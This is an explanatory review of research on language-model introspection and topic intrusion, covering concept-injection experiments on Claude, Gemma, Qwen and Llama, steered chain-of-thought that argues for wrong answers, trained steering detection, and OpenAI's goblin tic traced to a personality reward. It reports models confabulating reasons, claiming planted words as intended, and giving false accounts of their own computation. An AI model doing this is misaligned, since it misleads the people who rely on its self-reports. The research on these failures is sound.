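Anthropic wrote that Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge in most of its answers, but published no count, and the examples that users shared were probably among the funniest. The UCSF lab collected some of these, presented them to Claude 3 Opus as an interview with a dementia patient, and asked for a diagnosis. Opus's report listed confabulation and a lack of insight. Since the lab had selected the replies and told Opus that the patient had dementia, the diagnosis adds little to what a reader can see in Rice's conversation.

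Rice's copy also omits the message that prompted the greeting. The greeting was an intrusion if that message was a simple hello, but not if Rice had already brought up the bridge. The later replies are intrusions either way, because a question such as "who are you?" gives no reason to mention a bridge.

The copy includes a notice after nearly every reply that Golden Gate Claude is an experimental model demonstrating a technique from interpretability research, and that users should not expect reasonable responses. The notice was probably part of the web page and not of the model's context, which would fit Anthropic's statement that it had not used a system prompt. If the model could read the notice, its failure to name the cause would be more surprising, because the notice contained a strong clue.

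Another weakness of the game as evidence about steering is that its rule against mentioning San Francisco puts San Francisco in the context, so an ordinary model might also slip, especially while discussing the rule. Rice did not play the same game with an unaltered Claude 3 Sonnet. That comparison could also have tested the final admission. If the unaltered model had been given the same conversation as its own and had also concluded that it could not resist mentioning the bridge, this would have shown that the altered model could have made its admission just by reading the conversation.

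## Experiments in which models justify a steered answer or a planted word

Rice's conversation could not show whether Golden Gate Claude's explanations drew on anything beyond the text, because the steering also filled the text with mentions of bridges. Testing this requires keeping the text the same and changing only the earlier activations, which Lindsey did with a single out-of-place word.

### A planted word and a question about intention

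Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and immediately give the word that came to mind. He then prefilled Claude's answer with a randomly chosen word. In Anthropic's example, the sentence was about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and the planted answer was "bread". In the next message, he asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident.

The model typically apologised and called the word an accident. This was correct, but the model could have worked it out from the text alone, because bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting and any reader might suspect a mistake.

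Lindsey injected the concept of bread to test whether the model also used its earlier activations. He asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted their average for 100 other words. He added the result to the activations at the tokens of the sentence about the painting. The transcript did not change, but the altered activations could affect the model's later answer about intention.

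When "bread" was injected, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own and claimed to have been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting. It then backed away from this explanation as too strange. In Lindsey's other example, the model invented a more plausible reason and asserted it with confidence.

### Controls and results

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, at several injection strengths and in layers throughout the model. He compared trials with no injection, trials where the injected concept matched the planted word, and trials where it was an unrelated word. He used the unrelated words to check whether any disturbance at all would make the model apologise less. He also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten what it read.

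Injecting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 disown the planted word significantly less often, but only in a range of layers around a point slightly past the middle of the model. When Lindsey injected the concept after the planted word, at the tokens of the question about intention, he found no similar effect, so having the concept active while answering was not enough.

Lindsey ran the experiment on nine released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and on variants trained to refuse less. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops in apologies, and many others showed smaller ones. Each model's result is its largest drop at any strength and layer. Lindsey measured the drop cautiously, against whichever of the two comparison conditions had fewer apologies. But the largest drop across many settings, with 50 trials each, will be partly due to luck, so a small drop in one of the weaker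 models may mean little.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged each reply from its first 20 tokens at most, and a reply that claimed the word and later retreated still counted as acceptance. The rates therefore measure how often a model claims a planted word, but not how often it invents a story to explain the word, like the one in the "bread" example.

### What the model consults

The transcript was identical with and without the injection, so a model that only reread it would have given the same answer in both cases. Anthropic therefore concludes that the model checks its earlier activations for something like a plan to say the word. Lindsey suggests that attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, compare the word in the transcript with the model's stored prediction of what would come next. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly finds that a model can sometimes detect a concept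 injected earlier in its context.

The same check can produce a false claim of intention. When the experimenter injects "bread", the planted word matches the model's earlier activations, so the model claims it intended a word that the experimenter wrote. This claim meets Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality but is wrong about who produced the word. A model with access to its internal states can therefore still give a false account of its output if someone alters those states.

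The check is well suited to catching a prefilled word, which the model had not been about to write. It is less useful against topic intrusion from steering, because a steered model was about to write the word. If Golden Gate Claude had had such a check, its mentions of the bridge would probably have passed as intended.

A less introspective explanation is that adding "bread" at the tokens of the sentence may have changed the sentence's associations, so that bread seemed a natural response to a crooked painting. The model would then accept the word because it appeared to fit, without consulting any plan. The copying test does not rule this out, since a model can reproduce a sentence exactly and still associate it with the wrong things. A further test would be to ask the model whether "bread" would be a natural answer from somebody else. If the injection also raised the rate of "yes" answers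 to that question, explaining the result by the model's intentions would look too strong.

The results by layer are another reason for caution. In a related test, Lindsey used the same request but let the model answer. Injecting a concept about two thirds of the way through the model's layers worked best for getting it to name the concept while still being able to copy the sentence. But injection at that layer did not make the model accept a planted word, as it should have if acceptance depended simply on what the model would have said. Lindsey suspects that the model uses different mechanisms to report a concept and to check its output.

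The injection added a concept of bread and nothing about fiction, so the short story had no basis in the state the model was supposedly reporting. The model claimed intention and gave a reason for it in the same reply, but experimental evidence supports only the claim as a report of something internal. The reason is a rationalisation, much like Golden Gate Claude's claim that it had decided to be whimsical.

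### Steering a model away from its first answer

A model has to explain a planted word after the fact, whereas Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied what happens when steering pushes a model towards a wrong answer while it is still writing its reasoning. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four sets of yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

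The researchers first tried to read the answer from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning. They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gave them a direction:

w = average for "yes" − average for "no"

For example, if the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), w would be (2, −1). On new questions, activations that pointed more closely along w predicted a "yes".

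Cox and colleagues measured the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question would score higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. This probability is 0.5 for chance predictions and 1 for perfect ones. It was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social questions, 0.808 to 0.961 for sport, and lower for logical deduction, at 0.688 to 0.878. Logical deduction was also where written reasoning helped the models most overall, so they were probably still working out those answers as they wrote.

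The direction predicts the model's answer rather than the correct one. With written reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67.2% of the anachronism questions correctly, but the direction predicted its answers with a score of 0.988. A perfect detector of real anachronisms would have predicted those answers much less accurately, because so many of them were wrong.

Later reasoning can still change a model's early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually answer without it. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms.

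### How the steered models argued for wrong answers

To steer a model, Cox and colleagues took questions it had answered correctly and added a multiple of w to its activations at every token it generated. A positive multiple pushed the answer towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no".

In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it started from a true premise and correctly answered that the sentence was implausible. When the researchers added eight times w, it gave a false premise that made the wrong answer look reasonable, writing that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concluding that the sentence was plausible.

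Other steered answers contradicted the reasoning before them. Gemma 2 2B was given a text in which limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, and had to judge the statement that limes were the cheapest. When steered towards "no", it repeated that limes were the cheapest and then called the statement implausible.

Cox and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini sort the reasoning behind the changed answers by whether its premises were true and whether the answer followed from them. The table gives the labels for a random sample of 200.

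| Label | Premises | Does the answer follow? | Number out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | At least one false | Yes | 47 |
| Non-entailment | All true | No | 40 |
| Hallucination | At least one false | No | 108 |
| Sound reasoning | All true | Yes | 5 |

The judge must have mislabeled the five "sound" cases, since every answer in the sample was wrong. When it sorted the same 200 cases again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label and relabeled 13 of the 47 confabulations as hallucinations. The sample also mixes weak and strong steering. The share of hallucinations generally rose with steering strength, so the 54% in the table should not be expected at every strength. At the strongest settings, the models often failed to give a readable answer.

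"Confabulation" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the discussion of models' accounts. It means a false premise that supports the answer, in reasoning the model wrote before answering. Nobody asked the models afterwards to explain their answers. Some false premises were inevitable, because every changed answer was wrong and a coherent argument for a wrong answer needs a false premise. If the steering had pushed a model towards a correct answer, the model could have supported it with true statements, and its argument would have counted as sound reasoning under this method.

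Non-entailment is better evidence than confabulation that the written reasoning did not produce the answer, although confabulation looks like the worse failure. In the Messi case, steering may have produced the false premise, which may then have led the model to answer "yes", so the reasoning could be false and still be part of the cause. In the lime case, the reasoning supported the opposite answer, so something else must have determined the final answer.

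Steering along w may have changed the model's answers without changing a decision it had already made, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that this may simply have pushed the model towards the final "yes" or "no". Adding a random direction of the same size also changed some answers, up to about half at high strengths, as would happen if the model had started guessing. Steering along w changed more answers than adding a random direction in every comparison, and the gap was widest in the larger models.

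The method had little success with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The direction predicted the model's answers well only for anachronisms, and even there, steering with it changed hardly any more answers than steering with a random direction. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models settle more of the answer while they reason. However, in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) reports that steered reasoning models answered on an injected topic and sometimes explained the topic by inventing a correction from the user.

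### People who defend choices they did not make

People also give reasons for choices that an experimenter has shaped or swapped. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises studies of this. In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking survey, participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position. In choice-blindness experiments by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose between two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. In Wu's own experiment, 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and missed 91% of 200 swaps. One participant praised a swapped answer as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet.

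People's explanations, like the models', fit the apparent choice and leave out what the experimenter did. But a choice-blindness experiment changes only the evidence in front of a person, whereas Lindsey's injection changed only the model's internal state. His planted word without an injection is a closer match. Models usually disowned that word, whereas people usually accept a swap. This does not make models better at noticing a change, because "bread" was absurd and a swapped face is a plausible choice. Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. Unlike the people, the models could reread their original choice and their reasons for it. When only the choice remained in the conversation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still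 caught nearly every false claim.

### A reason that fits an answer and the cause that produced it

A model can also misdescribe its own processing when nobody has interfered with it. Lindsey notes that models can describe their calculations inaccurately, citing Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced the internal steps behind a model's answers. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, in which one adds the ones, carries the 1 and then adds the tens, but it had actually added them differently.

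The schoolbook method is a valid justification for the answer, because anyone who follows it will reach the right sum, but it does not describe what the model did. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this error.

We can judge whether a reason supports an answer by reading the two statements, but to tell whether it caused the answer, we need to know what the model would have said without it. In the Messi case, a researcher could keep the steering on, replace the false sentence about basketball with a true one, and see whether the model still answered "yes". If it did, the model didn't need the false premise to produce the answer. Hint tests rely on the same kind of comparison.

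To separate reasons from causes, Shkolnikov let random sampling determine which option a model picked, kept that pick in the conversation and asked the model to explain it. The explanations supported whichever option the model had picked. Because the random draw decided between the options, a reason that favoured one of them could not have settled the choice. In a control, he put both a choice and a reason for it into the conversation beforehand, and the model gave that reason when asked, so the models could report a reason that was already there.

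## Experiments on whether models can tell they are being steered

Golden Gate Claude never suggested that anybody had altered it, but Issa Rice never asked, so the model might have detected something odd without mentioning it. Researchers have since asked models directly. They steer a model towards a known concept, ask whether it notices anything, and compare its answer with the one it gives without steering.

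### How concept injection works

Researchers call this test concept injection, and most later versions follow Lindsey's. He builds the vector for a concept such as "dust" by the same subtraction as in his "bread" experiment, which removes what all requests to talk about a word have in common:

vector = activations for "dust" − average activations for other words

If the activations were only three numbers, (4, 1, 3) for dust and (1, 1, 5) on average, the vector would be (3, 0, −2). Lindsey then chooses a layer and a strength, and adds the vector to the activations at that layer while the model runs:

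new activations = original activations + strength × vector

At strength 2, this adds (6, 0, −4) at each token.

In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply. Control trials use the same text without an injection.

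The control trials are essential because a model could score well by guessing. If it claimed at random to notice a thought in 20% of all trials, it would "detect" about 20% of the injections without noticing anything. A detection rate is therefore informative only when compared with the false positive rate, the share of control trials in which the model claims to detect a thought.

### What Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed

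Lindsey tested 50 randomly selected words. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to notice a thought, made that claim before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. This figure is probably a little too high, since Lindsey picked the settings after trying many. None of the released Claude models produced a false positive in 100 control trials, although a true rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with that result.

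At these rates, a "yes" is far more informative than a "no". Suppose Lindsey ran 50 trials with an injection and 50 without. The model would say "yes" about 10 times and be right each time. It would say "no" about 90 times, and about 40 of those trials would have had an injection. A "no" would therefore lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

Requiring the claim to come first stops the model from learning of the injection by rereading its own output. When it starts its reply, the context is identical in injection and control trials because steering has not yet influenced any of its words. If it opens with "I notice" in one case and "I don't detect" in the other, the difference must come from its activations. In one trial that failed this requirement, the model denied noticing a thought, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", broke off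 with "wait, that's odd", and then reported a thought about amphitheatres. It could have discovered the thought by reading what it had just written.

An early answer supports only the claim that the model detected the injection. The model may then name the concept simply because the injection makes that word more likely.

Most trials failed, and some of the failures look like topic intrusion. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths the concept took over the reply. Injecting "vegetables", for example, produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me" with no report of anything unusual. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. Steering strong enough to make a subject intrude everywhere, as in Golden Gate Claude, may therefore be too strong for the model to report it.

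The result also depends on telling the model about injection in advance. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies gave any sign that the model had recognised the concept. A puzzled user's question is much closer to this one than to the original prompt, which told the model about injection.

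Lindsey tested whether a model steered towards bread claims to detect a thought because the claim lets it talk about bread. He invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could bring up bread without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

### How training produces the ability

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ability in open-weight models, whose activations outsiders can examine, unlike those of Claude models. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B detected a moderate share of injections and gave no false positives under the original prompt. They also gave no false positives when the prompt said that injections were rare and asked the model to be conservative. They did worse when the prompt did not mention injection or hinted at how an injected thought might feel.

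Models cannot detect injected thoughts before developers train them as assistants. The base version of Gemma 3, which has learned only to continue text, claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of trials with an injection. Its answers therefore did not distinguish the two kinds of trial, although the 40% rate could have looked impressive without the control trials.

Macar and colleagues looked for when the ability appears by testing OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published copies from each stage of its training. The model could first tell injections from controls after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on the preferred answers alone did not produce the ability. Examples from any single domain produced it to some extent. The ability therefore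 seems to be a by-product of learning to prefer one answer over another, and not something the model learned from texts about introspection.

In Gemma 3, Macar and colleagues traced detection to two groups of features. The first group, which they call gates, pushes the model towards answering "No" and is most active when nobody has injected anything. The second is a very large number of weaker features in earlier layers, which an injection activates and which then suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This is good evidence that the model's reports depend on a specific internal process, in which it answers "No" by default unless enough of the earlier features activate to suppress the gates.

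Some denials evidently come from training to refuse. When Macar and colleagues removed a refusal-producing direction from Gemma's activations, detection of steering at one strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that developers teach models to deny having thoughts or internal states, which would also suppress true reports of interference.

### How the wording of the prompt changes detection

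*Latent Introspection* tests whether a model can detect an injection that has already ended. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a prewritten first exchange, then switched the steering off and asked the model about it. The model's only evidence of the injection was the activations it had stored for that exchange. The researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes".

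At first the injection barely changed the probability that the model would say "yes", which was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added to the prompt a document that explained how a model could draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability then rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. If the document had only made the model more willing to say "yes", both figures should have risen sharply.

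When the researchers read the activations of intermediate layers as if they were the final output, they found a strong "yes" that appeared near the end of the network and faded in the last few layers. The model had apparently computed information about the injection that did not appear in its answer. This fits the default denial that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma, though nobody has tested whether the same kind of feature is responsible here.

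The document does not help every model, however. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where accuracy is the average of the "yes" rate on injected trials and the "no" rate on controls, and guessing scores 50%. Qwen's accuracy was higher still, at 84%, when the document was meaningless filler and the question was whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". But a model could answer that question correctly just because the concept was prominent in its processing, without recognising that anybody had put it there.

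### Whether steering simply makes models answer "yes"

Steering disturbs a model's processing, which could make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". It did not answer "yes" more often.

A much smaller model fails this check. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. They asked it whether it had detected an injected thought, along with unrelated questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Steering raised the model's preference for "yes" by almost the same amount on both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999. After they subtracted this general effect, no sign of detection remained.

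Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, checked Qwen3-235B for bias using questions that closely resembled the injection prompt, a harder test than plain factual questions, which showed little bias. At many layers, the steered model claimed that *another* model had received an injected thought as often as it claimed to have received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it agreed in 16.3% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

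At the settings where the model rarely made claims about another model, it still reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made any of these absurd claims. Lederman and Mahowald therefore conclude that it detects injections. But the raw detection rate overstates this ability, because the model would have given some of its "yes" answers without detecting anything. Lindsey's control used only factual questions, which may not reveal this kind of bias, and he did not report asking Claude about hands or cows.

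Hahami and colleagues used two tasks without yes-or-no answers, so a general tendency to say "yes" could not help the models. In the first, they showed models several numbered sentences, injected a concept into the activations for one of them, and asked which one it was. In the second, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. Moving the injection from sentence to sentence cancels any preference for a particular position.

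Guessing among the five sentences would be right 20% of the time. Llama's 8B model reached about 88% at its best setting and the 3B model about 65%, while the 1B model did no better than chance. The largest version of Google's Gemma 4 tested, with 26 billion parameters, identified the stronger of two injections in about 95% of trials on one set of concepts, where guessing would score 50%.

These are again the best results across many settings. Averaged over layers and strengths, the 8B model picked the right sentence out of ten only 16.8% of the time, against 10% by guessing. The injection might also make a sentence stand out, and the model could pick it for that reason without representing it as altered. Asking the model which sentence seems most important, with the same injection in place, would show how much of its accuracy this explains.

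### Noticing an injection without knowing its content

Lindsey's success rate combines detection with correct naming. Lederman and Mahowald separated the two by looking at which concepts models name when they are wrong. They tested two very large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but correctly named no more than 13.9% of the concepts.

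Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The models' wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partly recognised the concept, they should have given related words, such as "sand" for "dust". Qwen assigns "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word, so the wrong answers look like a default guess.

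Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. They attribute correct naming to the steering itself, which makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. To test this, they prefilled the model's acknowledgement of the instructions with the concept word, so that it seemed to have replied "Bread" instead of "Ok". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection improved by at most 11.4 percentage points, and neither model gave false positives when it saw the odd word without being steered. In another experiment, correct naming dropped sharply when the researchers stopped steering before the model began its reply.

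Other results support the separation between detecting steering and naming the concept. Lindsey found that the model detected a reversed concept vector, which has no obvious meaning, about as often as the original, but the words it then named followed no pattern. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, resetting the gates cut detection by about three quarters. But when they started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected something, it could still name the concept in 46.2% of cases, down from 57.7%.

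*Latent Introspection* provides the best evidence that a model retains information about the injected concept. After switching the steering off, the researchers asked the model to pick the concept from a list of nine. Under the most favourable prompt, it chose "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, though it never identified "cats" or "bread". The model answered with a number from a shuffled list, so a tendency to write the concept word could not explain the result. But under the same prompt, it was no better than chance at telling whether a concept had been injected.

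A model that keeps mentioning a bridge can name the subject by reading its own text. The useful part of its report would be the claim that something outside the conversation put the subject there, and that claim depends on the model detecting the steering.

### Training models to detect steering

Models detect steering much better when they are trained to. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, steered seven models during fine-tuning and taught them to report whether a concept had been injected and which one. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5%. It named 71.2% of the concepts correctly and gave no false positives. The gains varied widely, and Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections.

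The trained models learned to recognise a particular kind of steering. Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts by other methods and adjusted them to the same size. Trained Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as its training vectors, but at most 9% of those poorly aligned with them. It also did not detect 94% of random vectors, even though adding one interferes with the model just as much as adding a concept vector. The vector behind Golden Gate Claude came from a sparse autoencoder, and a model trained this way would probably detect such a vector only if it pointed in roughly the same direction as its training vectors.

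Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the original Gemma 2 9B gave the intended wrong answer 14.1% of the time, and the version trained to detect steering did so 39.6% of the time. This is partly because untrained models often produced gibberish under strong steering, while the trained ones gave fluent wrong answers. A version of Golden Gate Claude with this training might correctly report that somebody was steering it and still keep recommending the bridge.

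The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although weakening the fine-tuning's effect by a tenth recovered some of the lost score without reducing detection. Hahami and colleagues report much less damage from training Llama models to find the altered sentence. The 1B model's average accuracy at this task rose from 9.6%, which was no better than chance, to 60.6%.

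### A changed input or changed activations

A model that reports every injection may also report one in response to other things. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design, "somebody changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that can recognise only unusual states would pass. They therefore added a third condition, in which they left the activations alone and began the user's message with a series of sentences such as "You are obsessed with [concept]" and "Everything is about [concept]".

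The researchers first gave models the original choice between reporting an injected thought and reporting none. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection in control trials and did so in 10.9% of injection trials, which roughly reproduces Lindsey's pattern. But it also reported an injected thought in 48.5% of the trials where they had changed only the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B made the same mistake.

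This could have been the closest available answer to "something is influencing me", so the researchers then added a third option, that somebody had manipulated the prompt. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the version of this test that presents the instructions as a conversation.

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
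|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model registered the injections, since it seldom answered "nothing" when there was one. But in those cases it answered "manipulated prompt" almost as often as "injected thought". If the three conditions were equally common, the answer "injected thought" would be right 58% of the time, and "manipulated prompt" would be right 32% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In the other version of the test, Llama 70B was close to chance overall.

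The last row is the most surprising because the model could read the sentences about being obsessed in its context, yet in more than half of these trials it answered that nothing had happened. It may not have counted text in the user's message as a manipulated prompt, but the instructions described manipulating the prompt to make the model talk about a certain word, which is what those sentences did.

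Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, so their result does not show that Opus 4.1 would fail. Their choice of layer may also have made the task harder. In the main version of the test, the best setting for Llama 70B was layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's best layer was two thirds of the way through the model. Activations at layer 2 still largely reflect the words of the input, so an injection there may resemble unusual text more closely than a later one would.

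Some evidence also suggests that Claude models can distinguish injected concepts from text. When Lindsey injected a concept and gave the models an unrelated sentence, all the Claude models could both name the concept and copy the sentence well above chance, so they had not simply read the injection as an extra word. But he did not ask them whether a thought came from an injection or a misleading prompt.

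Singh and colleagues do not claim that this choice tests self-awareness. They accept that a system could monitor its own states and still not know where they came from. But users who encounter topic intrusion want to know where the subject came from. According to xAI, Grok's talk of South Africa came from a changed prompt, while Golden Gate Claude's talk of the bridge came from changed activations. The statement "Something is pushing me towards this subject" would have been true in both cases and given users reason not to trust the answers, but they still would not have known whether to look for an edited text file or for somebody with access to the model's internals.

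A question that suggests a cause may make a steered model's account less accurate. In one version of the *Latent Introspection* experiment, the researchers injected a concept into the model's activations but told it that they had fine-tuned its weights to favour the concept. The model detected this supposed fine-tuning about as well as it detected injection when they described the method correctly. A steered model might likewise say "yes" to a user who asks whether somebody has edited its system prompt, because it has detected a disturbance and takes the explanation from the question.

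### Detection rates compared

The studies below used different prompts, steering strengths and ways of judging replies, so small differences between their rates mean little. The ranges for Lederman and Mahowald cover the layers they tested and exclude incoherent replies.

| Study | Model | Detection | Correct naming | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20%, counting only correctly named concepts | Included in the detection figure | 0 in 100 trials |
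| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | The same, with the refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| *Latent Introspection* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | Tested separately | 0.2% |
| *Latent Introspection* | The same, with a document on introspection | 39.9% | Tested separately | 0.8% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
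| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | None beyond a general bias towards "yes" | Not tested | Not applicable |
| Hahami and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | About 95% at picking the stronger of two injections (chance 50%) | Not tested | Not applicable |
| Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect steering | 95.5% | 71.2% | 0% |
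| Singh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, two options | 10.9% | Not reported | 0% with nothing changed; 48.5% with a manipulated prompt |

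## Goblins in OpenAI's models: a topic that spread beyond the system prompt where it began

Grok sometimes attributed the South Africa replies to its training data. Training can make a subject intrude, and the best-documented example comes from OpenAI, whose models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training. VICE's *ChatGPT just got a weird new list of forbidden topics including gremlins* reports that users found phrases such as "goblin mode" in technical explanations.

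This intrusion was milder than Grok's because the answers stayed on the user's question. A single "gremlin" is not evidence of a problem, since technical writers have long used the word for mysterious faults. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". OpenAI could look for such a tic by counting words across ChatGPT's responses.

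### How OpenAI traced the habit

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming at the time. It did not publish the absolute frequency of either word.

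Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation". OpenAI then found that the word was especially common in conversations with users who had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Selecting it added a system prompt with instructions to be a nerdy, playful mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of this prompt that OpenAI published do not mention goblins.

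The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the word was 26.7 times as common there as in ChatGPT overall. The contrast with the other responses is larger still, because the Nerdy responses raise the overall average. Suppose 100,000 responses contained 1,000 mentions. The 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 667 of them, or one for every 3.7 responses. The other 97,500 would contain 333, or one for every 293. Whatever the total, the word was about 78 times as common under the Nerdy prompt:

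(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

This does not show that training was responsible. The prompt includes an instruction to be playful, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Because each comparison used the same task, differences in what users ask about cannot explain this result. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were.

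### How a reward for one personality affected the others

During this training, the model wrote answers under the Nerdy prompt and received higher rewards for those that better suited the personality. Some of the high-scoring answers mentioned goblins. Because training reinforced whole answers, the model learned to mention goblins as well as to be playful.

The model uses the same weights with or without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit could appear without it too. OpenAI tracked mentions during training under both conditions and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 10 to 20 per 100 answers with the prompt, they might double from 0.1 to 0.2 without it. The habit could therefore spread to every personality and still be far more common with the Nerdy one.

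Later training could strengthen the habit. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for fine-tuning, and a model trained on examples that mention goblins learns to write about goblins. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had first encouraged it.

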